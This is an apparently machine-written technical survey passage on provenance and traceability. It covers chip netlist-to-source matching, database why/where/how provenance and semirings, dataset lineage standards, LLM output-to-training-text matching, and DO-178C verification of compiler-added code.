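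2. For a full match, SynAlign follows the wiring in both directions from `n57` to the nearest nets it has already identified. If `n57` starts from `price` and `tax` and ends at `total`, and a net in the source has exactly the same start and end points, the two match.
3. A half match needs only one side to agree exactly. If the synthesis tool merged two identical additions, `n57` might also lead to a second register, `log`. Its start points would still agree with those of the original net, and SynAlign would choose the candidate with the most similar end points.
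4. A surrounding match uses the neighbours. If everything directly connected to a component comes from the same source line, the component gets that line too.
5. A partial match is the best remaining candidate. If a net in the netlist has n start points and shares m of them with a candidate, its score for that side is 5m / (n − m), so two shared points out of three score 10. SynAlign adds the score for the end points and takes the highest total.

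SynAlign matches only the registers in its first round, then uses those matches in the second to match the logic between them. It tries partial matching last in each round and uses surrounding matching only in the second. In RocketTile, a processor core, the first round involves only about 14% of the netlist's network, which saves a lot of time.

In one of two tests of SynAlign, Garg and Renau took a netlist, renamed a random share of its nets and matched it against the unchanged original. Every match was correct until they had renamed about 60% of the nets. Real synthesis is harder because it also changes the wiring. A renamed net still has an exact counterpart with the same neighbours, whereas a synthesis tool removes some nets, duplicates others and moves registers. Synthesis also changes far more than 60% of the names. Garg and Renau put the RocketTile netlist from Yosys at the equivalent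 of 90% to 95% of nets renamed. Accuracy also depends on which names survive. In two simpler processors, SynAlign made no mistakes even when every name except those of the registers had changed.

For the second test, the researchers picked assignments in the source at random and told the synthesis tool not to remove their signals. They then renamed these signals in the netlist, so that SynAlign could not use the names, and checked the results by hand. SynAlign found the right source location for 50% to 93% of the signals, depending on the design and the synthesis tool. Because the synthesis tool had to keep these signals, the test does not cover places where it had optimised the original signal away. Some errors were near misses. In one, SynAlign pointed to lines 233 and 245 when the correct lines were 232, 235 and 236.

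Full and surrounding matches were always right in this test, while half and partial matches were wrong about a quarter of the time. SynAlign tracks which method produced each link, so a designer can see which links to trust. Debug information from a compiler has no such marking, so a wrong line number looks the same as a right one. The weaker matches are common, though. In a RocketTile netlist from Design Compiler, a commercial synthesis tool, about half of all matches were partial.

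Partial matching can also link an added gate to a source line it did not come from, because it needs only one shared start point to propose a line. If someone inserted an extra gate between `price` and `total`, SynAlign could find a line for it as readily as for any other gate. This is acceptable for a designer looking for a slow line, who will read the proposed line and notice if it makes no sense. But a reviewer checking whether everything in the netlist came from the source cannot treat a link for every gate as proof that it did.

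Even a correct match can be of little use if the source location is imprecise. In the Verilog for RocketTile, line 241 opens a block that describes what happens at each clock tick, and the assignments follow on later lines. The software that read this Verilog for SynAlign turned the block into 122 registers and gave line 241 as the location of each. All 122 links are correct, since every register comes from that block, but a designer cannot use them to tell the registers apart. They also break the connection to the Chisel source. Line 252 of the Verilog, for example, assigns a value to one register and has a comment pointing to line 445 of a Chisel file, but a designer who arrives at line 241 does not see that comment.

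### Links as an aid to repair

Carried links can help even when they have gaps. *GRODE-RTL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the `src` attributes from Yosys to help language models repair faulty Verilog. Each of the 30 faults was a wrong constant, operator or signal at least 50 lines from the declaration of the register where the error first appeared. GRODE-RTL synthesises the faulty design and follows the gates backwards from that register until it reaches other registers or the circuit's inputs. It then converts the gates to source lines and sorts those lines by distance from the register. The model sees all the nearest lines, up to four at each of the next three distances, and only a count of the rest.

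Three models repaired 40.0% of the faults on average when they could only search the source, and 61.1% with GRODE-RTL. Timeouts explain part of the difference. One model, GLM-5.2, repaired 11 faults with GRODE-RTL that it had failed to repair without it, and six of the earlier attempts had timed out. But in three further runs, every model again did better with GRODE-RTL than with plain searching.

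Most of the benefit seems to come from the links and less from how GRODE-RTL arranges them. In the repeated runs, a plain list of the linked lines did about as well as the sorted view for two of the three models. Zhou and colleagues also gave one model a random selection of lines. It repaired 16 of the 30 faults, compared with 18 with the plain list, but a difference of two faults in a single run is weak evidence. The same model also repaired 16 when given every linked statement and connection. In one case, this full view was 27,871 characters long, and the model never attempted a repair.

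A source line that only connects one signal to another becomes a wire, so there is no gate to carry its `src` and no link to follow. Zhou and colleagues found such lines by searching the source text, so GRODE-RTL has reconstructed links as well as carried ones. In one published view, two of the links led to lines that contained only the word `end`.

### Source recovered from a netlist

Sometimes the original source is unavailable, as with an old chip or a component from another company. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a new one. The model uses specialised tools to simulate the netlist, fit formulas to its outputs and turn those formulas into Verilog. A separate check then looks for any input on which the new Verilog and the netlist differ. If it finds one, the model revises its attempt.

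RTLREX recovered readable source for all 30 netlists in a set from a 2022 design contest, and each source was proved to match its netlist on every possible input. The best earlier method had recovered 26. The netlists averaged 6,913 gates, while the recovered descriptions averaged about 13 additions, multiplications and conditions, and the longest had 74. On a second set of 100 circuits, RTLREX received only a table of inputs and outputs for each circuit. It again matched every circuit exactly, but 20 of the descriptions were bit-by-bit logic that did not reveal what the circuit was for. All the circuits in both sets were combinational, meaning they had no registers, so the results do not extend to a whole processor.

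With such a proof, a reviewer can learn what the netlist does by reading the recovered source, but not whether the designer wrote anything like it. The same function can be written as a formula, a list of cases or a network of simple operations, and the proof holds for any of them. The recovery process can also add features of its own. When Tang and colleagues gave the same model the second set of circuits without the specialised tools, it found formulas for three of the circuits, but these failed on a few inputs, so it added special cases to correct the results. The corrected versions matched the tables exactly, but a reader could easily mistake the special cases for the designer's decisions.

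A reviewer also cannot use the recovered source to find out whether the netlist departs from the original. If a synthesis tool had introduced an error, or an attacker had added a function, the recovered source would include it and still match the netlist. The reviewer could only recognise it as wrong by knowing what the circuit should do. One of the contest circuits adds two numbers and, under certain conditions, treats a sum of 511 as 511 but a sum of 512 as −512. RTLREX reproduced this behaviour correctly, but without the original source or its documentation, a reviewer cannot tell whether the designer intended it.

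## Provenance of query results and datasets

Database query results are easier to trace to their source than the gates in a chip, which are hard to trace because a synthesis tool can rewrite the circuit in so many ways. A query combines a few kinds of operation, such as filtering a table or joining two tables, and each has an exact definition, so a program can work out which input rows led to which output rows. Database researchers call this information data provenance, or lineage, and distinguish several kinds.

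### Why, where and how

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, use the tables of an online travel portal to explain the differences. The tables below are a shortened version, with a letter for each row.

| Row | Agency | Based in | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | BayTours | San Francisco | 415-1200 |
| s | HarborCruz | Santa Cruz | 831-3000 |

| Row | Agency | Destination | Type of tour |
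|---|---|---|---|
| p | BayTours | Santa Cruz | boat |
| q | BayTours | Monterey | boat |
| u | HarborCruz | Monterey | boat |
| v | HarborCruz | Carmel | train |

Suppose a query finds the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. The database joins each agency to its tours, keeps the boat tours, discards every column except name and phone, and merges identical rows. The answer has two rows, (BayTours, 415-1200) and (HarborCruz, 831-3000).

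**Why-provenance** consists of the input rows that justify an answer. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced the term. It is defined using witnesses, and a witness is a set of input rows that is enough for the query to return the answer. The BayTours answer has the witnesses {p, r} and {q, r}, because the query needs the agency's row and either boat tour's row. Adding any other row to a witness gives another witness, so the definition keeps only a small collection from which the rest can be built. An earlier method listed every contributing row, {p, q, r}, which does not show that p and q are interchangeable.

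The **where-provenance** of a value is the cell the query copied it from. The number 415-1200 came from the phone cell of row r. *Language-integrated provenance* (2016) gives a wrong phone number in a result as a typical reason for wanting this information. Rows p and q help justify the BayTours answer, but nobody has to check them to correct the number. If HarborCruz had the same phone number, the one in the BayTours answer would still come only from r. A total or an average has no where-provenance in this sense, because the query calculates it.

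**How-provenance** also describes how the rows were combined. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) represents it as a polynomial, with multiplication for rows that the query uses together and addition for alternatives. The polynomial for the BayTours answer is p·r + q·r, with one term for each of its two derivations.

All three kinds of provenance depend on how the query is written. The agency's name is in both tables, so a query that takes it from the second table instead of the first returns the same answer, but the where-provenance of "BayTours" changes from a cell in r to cells in p and q. Cheney and colleagues give similar examples for the other two kinds, in which a redundant join adds extra witnesses and extra terms. Only the minimal witnesses, which contain no unnecessary rows, stay the same however the query is written. A reviewer who compares provenance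 before and after a query is rewritten may therefore see differences even though the result is the same.

### Calculating with provenance

The polynomials work because of a structure called a semiring. This is a set of values that can be added and multiplied under most of the usual rules. Order does not matter, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Subtraction is not required. Each row carries a value from the semiring, and the query operations act on the values as well as the rows:

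- A join multiplies the values of the two rows it combines.
- A filter multiplies by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails.
- A union, or any step that merges identical rows, adds their values.

In the example, the join and filter produce two boat-tour rows for BayTours, with values p·r and q·r. Removing the destination column makes the two rows identical, so the query merges them and adds their values.

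A reviewer can now replace the letters with numbers. Suppose row p turns out to be wrong. Setting p to 0 leaves q·r, so BayTours stays in the answer. Setting r to 0 makes both terms 0, and BayTours disappears. The numbers can also count copies. If the tables contain p twice, q once and r three times, and the query keeps duplicates, BayTours appears

2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9 times.

Green and colleagues proved that substituting values afterwards gives the same result as running the query on the changed data. This holds for queries that only filter rows, join or union tables, and remove or rename columns. The reviewer can therefore check how a doubtful source row affects the result without rerunning the query.

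The same polynomial works with other kinds of value. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) lists several uses, including finding the cheapest way to reach a result and the security clearance needed to see it. For clearance, multiplication takes the stricter of two levels and addition takes the looser. If p is secret, q is public and r is confidential, the first derivation is secret and the second is confidential, so confidential clearance is enough.

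Calculating probabilities takes more care. Suppose p and q each have a 50% chance of being correct, r has an 80% chance, and the three are independent. Substituting these figures into the polynomial gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which double-counts the case where both tours are correct. The right answer is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) avoids the mistake by first turning the polynomial into a true-or-false formula and then calculating the probability that the formula is true. For some queries, this calculation is too large to be practical.

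A plain list of contributing rows loses much of this information. In an example from Green and colleagues, two answers depend on the same rows, x and y, but one has the polynomial 2x² + xy and the other has 2y² + xy. With five copies of x and one of y, the first answer appears 55 times and the second 7 times. Removing x because it is wrong leaves only the second answer.

Sums need an extension, because the polynomial records which rows went into a total but not the amounts. Pintor, Costa and Moreira (2025), in *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting*, give the example of a telephone company that adds up call times for each model of equipment. For one model, with three calls c₁, c₂ and c₃ on two devices d₁ and d₂, the annotation is in essence

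(c₁·d₁) ⊗ 100 + (c₂·d₂) ⊗ 150 + (c₃·d₁) ⊗ 100.

The symbol ⊗ attaches an amount to its provenance. The total is 350, and removing the row for d₁ reduces it to 150.

### Rows that are missing

If someone had entered HarborCruz's boat tour as "ferry", HarborCruz would be missing from the answer. Its polynomial would be 0, but every missing row has the polynomial 0, so this would not explain the absence. **Why-not provenance** explains why a row is missing. One method finds the step that removed the row. Here, the join pairs s with u, and the filter for boat tours discards the pair. Another method finds changes to the data that would bring the row back, such as correcting the type in u or adding a new boat tour. The second method can produce a very long list, because a new tour could go to any destination.

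*PUG* (2018) presents a system for both why and why-not provenance. The reviewer has to name a missing row before any such system can explain its absence, and someone who has never heard of HarborCruz will not notice that it is missing. Tracing forward from the source can help, because it would show that row s has no effect on the answer.

When a query looks for agencies with no boat tours, an agency appears in the answer because certain rows do not exist. Addition and multiplication cannot express this. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* calls the restriction to queries without negation a main limitation of the semiring method. Sen and colleagues add a third operation, a form of subtraction that stops at zero, so that ProvSQL can handle such queries.

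### The cost of tracking rows

A database can record provenance while it runs a query or reconstruct it later from the query, the inputs and the output. Cheney and colleagues call these the eager and lazy approaches, and they resemble the carried and reconstructed links of chip design. The lazy approach adds no overhead to the original query, but it fails if the source data is no longer available.

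ProvSQL is an eager system that extends the PostgreSQL database. Sen and colleagues found that queries took around two to three times as long with provenance as without. Pintor and colleagues compared ProvSQL with their own system, DataProv, and two older ones. The table shows the average extra time on six queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark for business databases.

| System | Extra time, 100 MB database | Extra time, 1 GB database |
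|---|---|---|
| ProvSQL | 24,848% | 6,126% |
| Perm | 187% | 420% |
| GProM | 75% | 191% |
| DataProv | 13% | 101% |

At 1 GB, ProvSQL took about 62 times as long as the plain queries. Sen and colleagues had tested the same six queries and reported high overhead on two of them, though still below a factor of four. They also found ProvSQL faster than GProM, but on other queries. Pintor and colleagues suspect that ProvSQL is slow because of how its functions step through rows. The tests may also have measured different work, since ProvSQL normally stores a compact network of operations and writes out a full polynomial only on request. Each team found its own system the fastest, so neither result reliably predicts what a new user would see.

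Storage can be a bigger problem than time. On the 1 GB database, DataProv's annotations took up about 38 times as much space as the query results for one group of simple queries and about 2,170 times as much for another group. A total over a million rows has a million terms in its annotation. For one query, the annotation exceeded PostgreSQL's 1 GB limit for a single piece of text.

Recording less greatly reduces the overhead of tracking. *Smoke* (Psallidas and Wu, 2018) describes a database engine that stores only the row numbers linking inputs to outputs, and reuses tables that the query has to build anyway. Tracking made the first TPC-H query, which summarizes the benchmark's largest table, take 22% longer. ProvSQL ran out of memory on that query when the database was larger than 2 GB. However, Smoke does not record how the rows were combined, and it is a separate engine, whereas ProvSQL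 can be added to a database already in use.

*Cost-based Selection of Provenance Sketches for Data Skipping* (2025) saves space by marking blocks of rows instead of single rows. The marked blocks contain every row that contributed to the query result, along with some that did not. This lets a database skip irrelevant data, which is the paper's purpose, but a reviewer would still have to search each block for the rows that contributed.

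### Records of jobs and datasets

A company with thousands of data pipelines usually records only which job read and wrote which tables. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a general vocabulary for such records, called PROV, in 2013. PROV has three basic types. An **entity** is a thing such as a table or a report, an **activity** is something that happens over time, such as a run of a program, and an **agent** is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for it. A PROV record might state that Monday's run used the sales table, that the run generated the weekly report, and that a particular analyst was responsible for it. (PROV-AGENT extends the vocabulary to the work of AI agents.)

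PROV lets an entity be any size. *Relational Database Data Lineage Ontology* (2026) defines separate versions of PROV's "was derived from" relation for tables, columns, rows and single values. In principle, a PROV record could therefore be as detailed as where-provenance, but someone still has to collect the links.

OpenLineage is an open standard for automatically collecting lineage records, which show the datasets a process read and wrote. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it is the dominant one. A job is a named process, and each execution of it is a run. The software that executes the job sends a message when a run starts, completes or fails, listing the datasets the run read and wrote. Optional blocks called facets hold further details, such as column names or quality measurements. The 7 April release, described in OpenLineage's *1.46.0* (2026), adds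 the location of the source code for jobs in dbt, a tool that runs SQL transformations, so a reviewer can find the query text as well as the tables.

By default, OpenLineage treats every input of a job as a source of every output. In *Toward More Precise Lineage*, Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues give the example of a job that copies table A into C and table B into D. A program reading the record may also infer false links from A to D and from B to C. Some companies use lineage to apply a table's privacy restrictions to everything derived from it, so D could be restricted because A contains personal data.

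Column-level lineage can remove these false links. It records, for example, that the phone column in the boat-tour answer comes from the phone column of the agency table. The record is the same for every row, so it does not show which agency a number belongs to. Many tools can detect how tables are connected but not how their columns are, and OpenLineage's current format has no way to record table connections alone. Obuchowski and colleagues have proposed a facet in which a job explicitly lists the inputs of each output, including columns where that information is available. The proposal is still experimental.

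Job-level records can cover far more data than row-level ones. Meta's lineage system tracks graphs with billions of nodes, according to *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026), but it does not check whether a process worked correctly internally. A reviewer who doubts a figure can use such a record to find the job that produced it and the tables to inspect. To find the row responsible, they need either the query and its inputs or row-level provenance.

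### Steps with hidden workings

The methods for rows and columns assume that a program can read the query. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) points out that a query may call a stored procedure, which is a program kept inside the database. The procedure may read sensitive columns that don't appear in the query, so a tool that examines only the query text will miss them.

A tool can conservatively assume that every output of a hidden step depends on every input. *KathDB* (2025) describes a database for text, images and tables that applies this rule to operations that combine many rows, such as sorting and totals. The rule misses no true links, but most of the links it records may be false. If a step turns 1,000 input rows into 1,000 output rows, the rule records a million links. If the step handles each row separately, only 1,000 of those links, or 0.1%, are true. In polynomial form,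 each output would be the product of all 1,000 inputs, so setting one doubtful row to 0 would wrongly remove every output.

Sometimes every output depends on every input. If a report shows each agency's share of total sales, a change to one agency's sales changes all the shares. All the links are correct, but they don't help a reviewer decide where to look. For that, the reviewer needs to know how much each input affects each output, which the links don't record.

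Another option is to remove an input, run the step again and see what changes. This can mislead when one input can substitute for another. In the boat-tour example, removing p or q alone changes nothing, so a reviewer who removes one row at a time would conclude that only r matters. To find every witness this way, they might have to try every combination of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million combinations.

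Repeated runs are especially awkward when the hidden step is a language model, because each run costs money and the model may word its answer differently. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) lists cost and ambiguous queries and data among the obstacles to tracing such steps. Its system, BLIP, looks for the provenance of a single model call and does not yet cover a series of steps.

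### Matching a model's output to its training text

A language model's output depends on its training data as well as on the text it receives. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data for passages that appear in the model's answers. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

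OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of a language model's answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. For speed, it uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. For each starting point in the answer, the longest match is next to where the text from that point would fit in the index, so one lookup is enough.

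Most matches are short and ordinary, so OLMoTrace keeps only those with the least common combinations of words. It limits the number of matches to 5% of the answer's length in tokens, which is 23 matches for an answer of 458 tokens, the average in one test. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges overlaps and ranks the documents by how closely they resemble the whole conversation. The search and retrieval took 4.46 seconds on average.

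In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in a training document. A user can open the document and judge whether it is reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output or as evidence for it.

A match shows only that two pieces of text are equal. In a database, where-provenance is reliable because the query specifies which cell it copies, so another cell with the same value is not part of the provenance. No such query specifies the source of a language model's output. The model might have learned about the Space Needle from a document that used different words, and then produced a common phrase that also appears elsewhere. Several documents might each have been enough, like p and q, so removing any one of them would have made no difference. The ten documents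 shown may also be a random sample of many more.

To test whether a document caused an answer, researchers would have to retrain the model without it. Influence functions estimate the effect mathematically, without retraining, but Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) tests a related method on a smaller problem, which it defines as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. The benchmark it uses counts an example as correct if it expresses the same fact. A high score therefore shows that a method finds relevant text, which may not be the text that caused the output.

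OLMoTrace can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed item. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short fragments that remain occur in many other programs.

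## Output that no source accounts for

A query can only filter, copy and combine what its tables contain, so a database can usually identify the input rows behind each result. Compilers are less constrained and routinely add instructions that nobody wrote. **Unexplained output** is what remains after a reviewer has followed every link from output to source. To know whether a pipeline did only what its source specified, the reviewer has to account for this output. The aviation industry has had a rule about it since 1992.

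### A rule for airborne software

Developers of aircraft software seek approval under DO-178C, guidance that the standards body RTCA published in 2011. They write tests from the requirements and then measure **structural coverage**, or how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. Code that no test reaches may not correspond to any requirement. *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Handbook* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), written at Boeing for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that tests based on requirements generally reveal missing functions, while coverage analysis generally reveals functions that nobody specified.

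Developers can measure coverage on the source code, but the aircraft runs machine code. If a compiler, linker or other tool adds code to Level A software, and developers cannot trace that code directly to source statements, section 6.4.4.2b of DO-178C requires them to verify separately that it is correct. The rule applies to code that "introduces branches or side effects that are not immediately apparent" in the source.

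The standard example is an array-bounds check. Suppose a program contains the line `x = table[i]`, and `table` has ten elements, numbered 0 to 9. The compiler may insert a test that jumps to an error handler if `i` is outside that range. A single run with `i` equal to 3 executes the whole source line, so source coverage is complete, but the program never jumps to the error handler. The run would still succeed if the compiler had mistakenly set the upper limit to 10.

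In *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, a paper from the tool supplier LDRA, Morton points out that the rule requires correctness but not necessarily coverage. For a bounds check, a reviewer should confirm that the inserted code compares the right variable with the right limits. Ideally, the rest of the design keeps `i` in range, so no test can reach the error handler.

Compiled code counts as "untraceable" here when testing its source line does not fully test that code. The bounds check for `x = table[i]` is untraceable in this sense, even though it clearly belongs to that line and a compiler could record the link.

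### Finding and justifying added code

In 2002, a group of regulators called the Certification Authorities Software Team explained how to apply the rule in a position paper known as CAST-12. According to LDRA's *Source code to object code traceability*, the group came from Asia, Europe and the Americas, and the paper is now defunct. CAST-12 allowed developers to compare the complete program's source by hand with its assembly code, a readable form of the machine code, and look for anything the source statements didn't need. They could also analyse a smaller sample program that used the same kinds of statement.

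Rapita Systems, another tool supplier, says developers can reuse an analysis of samples in later projects if they keep the same compiler, options and coding rules. If they examine the finished program instead, they have to start again whenever the source or the compiler options change. But Morton warns that the sample approach assumes a compiler translates each kind of statement the same way in every combination. The approach also gives developers a reason to avoid updating the compiler, even when the old version has known problems.

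AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) applies the sample approach to one version of the company's compiler for Ada, a language common in aviation. AdaCore worked through the language's reference manual and wrote code samples for every feature that the chosen settings allowed. Its analysts then read the assembly code for each sample, looking especially for unexpected jumps and calls. They classified code as directly traceable if its structure matched the source closely enough that full coverage of one would imply full coverage of the other.

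One sample contains the statement `return A rem B;`, which returns the remainder when A is divided by B. The compiler turns it into eight instructions:

1. Two instructions compare B with −1 and jump to the last two if they are equal.
2. Four calculate A − (A / B) × B, rounding the division towards zero, and return the result.
3. Two return 0.

The source does not check whether the divisor is −1. The compiler adds that check because dividing the smallest 32-bit integer, −2³¹, by −1 gives 2³¹, which is one more than the largest. The remainder after division by −1 is always 0, so the program can return 0 without dividing. A test with A = 83 and B = 13 executes the whole source statement but only six of the eight instructions.

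AdaCore classified this code as untraceable and then justified it. The analysts wrote four requirements for the operation, including that the result must be 0 whenever B is −1. They also wrote six test cases, one of which divides the smallest integer by −1. All six passed, and together they executed all eight instructions.

The classification can depend on the data type as well as the operation. If the types of A and B exclude negative values, the compiler leaves out the test for −1, and the code for `rem` is directly traceable. Ordinary multiplication and division are also directly traceable, but shifting the bits of an 8-bit number is not, because the compiler adds a branch for shifts of eight places or more. AdaCore lists hidden calls separately. For example, the compiler may copy a large block of data by calling an operating system routine, and developers then need certification evidence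 for that routine too.

In total, AdaCore compiled 344 samples and carried out 48 additional verifications, all with the expected results. Eleven samples combined several language features, and none of them produced a new kind of untraceable code. This is some reassurance about Morton's concern, but eleven samples cover few of the possible combinations. AdaCore also has an interest in the result, since it makes the compiler and announced this kind of analysis as a commercial package (AdaCore, 2009). Readers can at least check individual cases using the published tests and assembly listings.

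Bounds checks do not appear among the results because AdaCore compiled the samples with an option that suppresses all checks defined by the language. Developers often choose compiler options and coding rules that reduce the amount of added code they have to verify. However, a program without bounds checks does not detect an out-of-range index, so developers must rule out such errors in another way.

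### Coverage measured on machine code

DO-178C also lets developers measure coverage on the machine code itself. A tool that did this would have shown that two of the eight instructions for `rem` had not run. But Rapita Systems explains in a 2014 article that if the compiler has simplified part of the source, tests can execute every machine instruction without exercising everything the programmer wrote.

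At Level A, developers must meet a demanding standard called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Where a decision combines several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can affect the outcome independently. Chilenski and Kurtz found that taking every machine-code branch in both directions is not generally enough to meet this standard. Consider the decision "(A or B) and C", which a program evaluates from left to right and stops as soon as it knows the answer:

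| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | not evaluated | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | false | not evaluated | false |

Each condition is true in at least one test and false in another, so every branch has gone both ways. But the outcome is false both times the program evaluates B, so the tests don't show that B can affect the outcome. A fourth test, with A false and both B and C true, would show that it can.

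### Two conditions, one branch

AdaCore looked mainly for branches that the compiler had added, but a compiler can also remove them. In one of AdaCore's samples, the compiler turns an `if` statement into a single instruction that selects one of two values without branching.

*Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization* (Weiss and Schulz, 2026) examines how such changes affect coverage measured from an **execution trace**. Many processors can emit a compressed record of which way each branch went. With this record and a copy of the program, one can reconstruct the sequence of instructions that ran. Weiss and Schulz work for Accemic Technologies, which sells trace tools and has applied for a patent on a remedy they describe, but their examples don't depend on the company's tools, and anyone can reproduce the compiler output.

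They use this line of C:

`if ((a == 0) && (b == 0)) act();`

Without optimisation, the compiler creates one branch for each condition. At a high optimisation level, Clang combines `a` and `b` with a bitwise "or", which gives zero only if both are zero, so one branch is enough. The table shows what a trace reveals for three pairs of inputs.

| a, b | Trace of the unoptimised program | Trace of the optimised program |
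|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | `a` is zero, `b` is zero | `act` runs |
| 0, 1 | `a` is zero, `b` is not | `act` does not run |
| 1, 7 | `a` is not zero, `b` not evaluated | `act` does not run |

In the optimised program, the last two traces are identical. The trace is complete and the program is correct, but the trace does not show which condition stopped `act` from running. A tester cannot use it to demonstrate MC/DC, because the tests might have exercised only one of the conditions. No improvement in the tracing hardware would help, because the processor never makes the two decisions separately.

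The select instruction is easier to misread. For `b = (a == 0) ? 42 : b;`, the optimised program uses a select instruction instead of a branch, and a typical trace shows that the instruction ran but not which value it chose. A tool that marks the source line as covered because its instruction ran would make it look as if the tests had tried both choices.

Tools that do not use a trace handle the two-condition example differently. GCC 15.2 can produce a condition-coverage report itself. Without optimisation, the report counts four outcomes, because each of the two conditions can be true or false. With optimisation, which merges the conditions, it counts only two. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 7) exercise three of the original four outcomes, because the program never evaluates `b` when it is non-zero, but both outcomes of the merged condition. Optimisation would therefore raise the score from 75%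 to 100% with no new tests.

Clang 22.1 inserts its coverage counters before it optimises, which keeps the two conditions separate, so its report includes both. But the report describes the program with counters, and without them the same compiler merges the conditions. Neither compiler's report includes a warning that optimisation can merge conditions. Both reports also depend on how the programmer writes the source. If the programmer combines `a` and `b` by hand with a bitwise operator, neither report includes the two original conditions.

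### Classifying and reporting the gaps

Weiss and Schulz separately classify each obligation in the source and each region of machine code in the output. An obligation is something the tests have to exercise, such as a condition being true.

| Source obligation | Region of machine code |
|---|---|
| Preserved one-to-one | Directly attributable to a source obligation |
| Split into several pieces | Ambiguously attributable |
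| Merged with other obligations | Compiler-generated |
| Cloned or inlined into several places | Unmapped |
| Eliminated | |

The entries in a row do not correspond to each other. An eliminated obligation leaves no machine code to classify, and compiler-generated code has no source obligation, so a single list could not describe both the obligations and the code. In the two-condition example, the obligations for `a` and `b` have merged. The remaining branch clearly belongs to the `if` statement as a whole, but a reviewer cannot attribute its outcome to either condition. In AdaCore's `rem` example, the source statement remains, and the compiler generated the test for −1.

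Weiss and Schulz also propose that a tool's report should list as unresolved every obligation that the tool cannot attribute. The tool should never count such an obligation as covered or silently drop it from the total. Developers who exclude an obligation should document why. The report should also state separately whether the trace was valid, how many obligations the tool could attribute, and how many of those the tests covered.

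Suppose a program has 100 obligations. A tool can attribute 80 of them, and the tests cover 76 of those 80. Coverage would be 95% if the report dropped the other 20 and 96% if it counted them as covered. Under the proposed rule, the report would show 76 covered, 4 not covered and 20 unresolved. The tests may have exercised all 20, but the trace doesn't show whether they did.

Developers can reduce the number of unresolved obligations by testing a less optimised build instead of the one they ship. They can also restrict what the compiler may do, or add counters as Clang does. Accemic adds small markers to the source to keep the conditions separate through optimisation. Weiss and Schulz tried this on the two-condition example. The trace then distinguished all three pairs of inputs, but the function grew from 10 to 22 bytes. In a timing test on another processor, three calls took 508 clock cycles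 instead of 442. These results come from one small function, so they are weak evidence of how much a whole program would grow or slow down. Developers would also have to check that the markers survived in each new build.

For simpler measures, the links may be good enough without such changes. Weiss, Schulz and a colleague found in an earlier paper, *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026), that debug information works acceptably for line coverage when optimisation is modest. It works much less well for conditions in heavily optimised programs.

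### Harmless additions, lost links and unwanted functions

Output can lack a link to a source for very different reasons. The compiler may have added something harmless or even necessary, like the test for −1. The output may have come from the source normally and then lost its link. Or it may do something nobody wanted.

Weiss and Schulz give an example of a lost link. They wrote a test of two conditions as a macro, a named piece of text that the compiler expands wherever the name appears. In the optimised program, the instructions for the first condition had the number of the line where the macro was used, but those for the second had line 0, meaning no source line. In the debug information, the second condition therefore looked like code that the compiler had added, although the programmer had written it.

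A program can also contain an unwanted function that its source does not show. In *putting trust in software code*, Wysopal recounts how Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that inserts a back door into the system's login program. A programmer who read the login program's source would find nothing wrong.

| Machine code | Who or what put it there | What the debug information might show |
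|---|---|---|
| Test for −1 in `rem` | Compiler, to prevent an overflow | No line, or the line with `rem` |
| Second condition in the macro | Programmer | Line 0 |
| Back door in the login program | Attacker, through the compiler | No line, or a line from the login program |

The absence of a link therefore tells a reviewer where to look, but not what they will find. LLVM's internal label for compiler-generated instructions would separate some additions from lost links, but a compiler could apply the same label to a back door. To tell the cases apart, someone has to work out what the code does and whether the program needs it. (An AI agent can likewise take actions that no instruction calls for.)

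AdaCore's procedure lets others check this judgement, because the analysts write down what the added code should do and then test it. Rapita Systems also recommends starting with a written requirement, and notes that neither DO-178C nor its companion document gives specific guidance on verifying added code. A reviewer who finds a lost link can repair it instead. If nobody can explain the code, it should stay listed as unresolved.

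### Why complete links are not enough

A program can contain an unwanted function even if every piece of output is linked to a source. In the toy program, line 3 is `total = price + tax`. Suppose a tampered compiler translates it into the expected addition and a second instruction that copies the total to memory that another program can read. If the compiler links both instructions to line 3, a search for output without a source won't find the second instruction.

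Coverage analysis would not reveal the copy either, because every test of line 3 executes both instructions. The tests pass because the printed total is right. Chilenski and Kurtz considered where faults could occur between the requirements and the finished program, and compared coverage analysis of source, object code and the final executable at each place. In most of these places, none of the three was guaranteed to find the fault.

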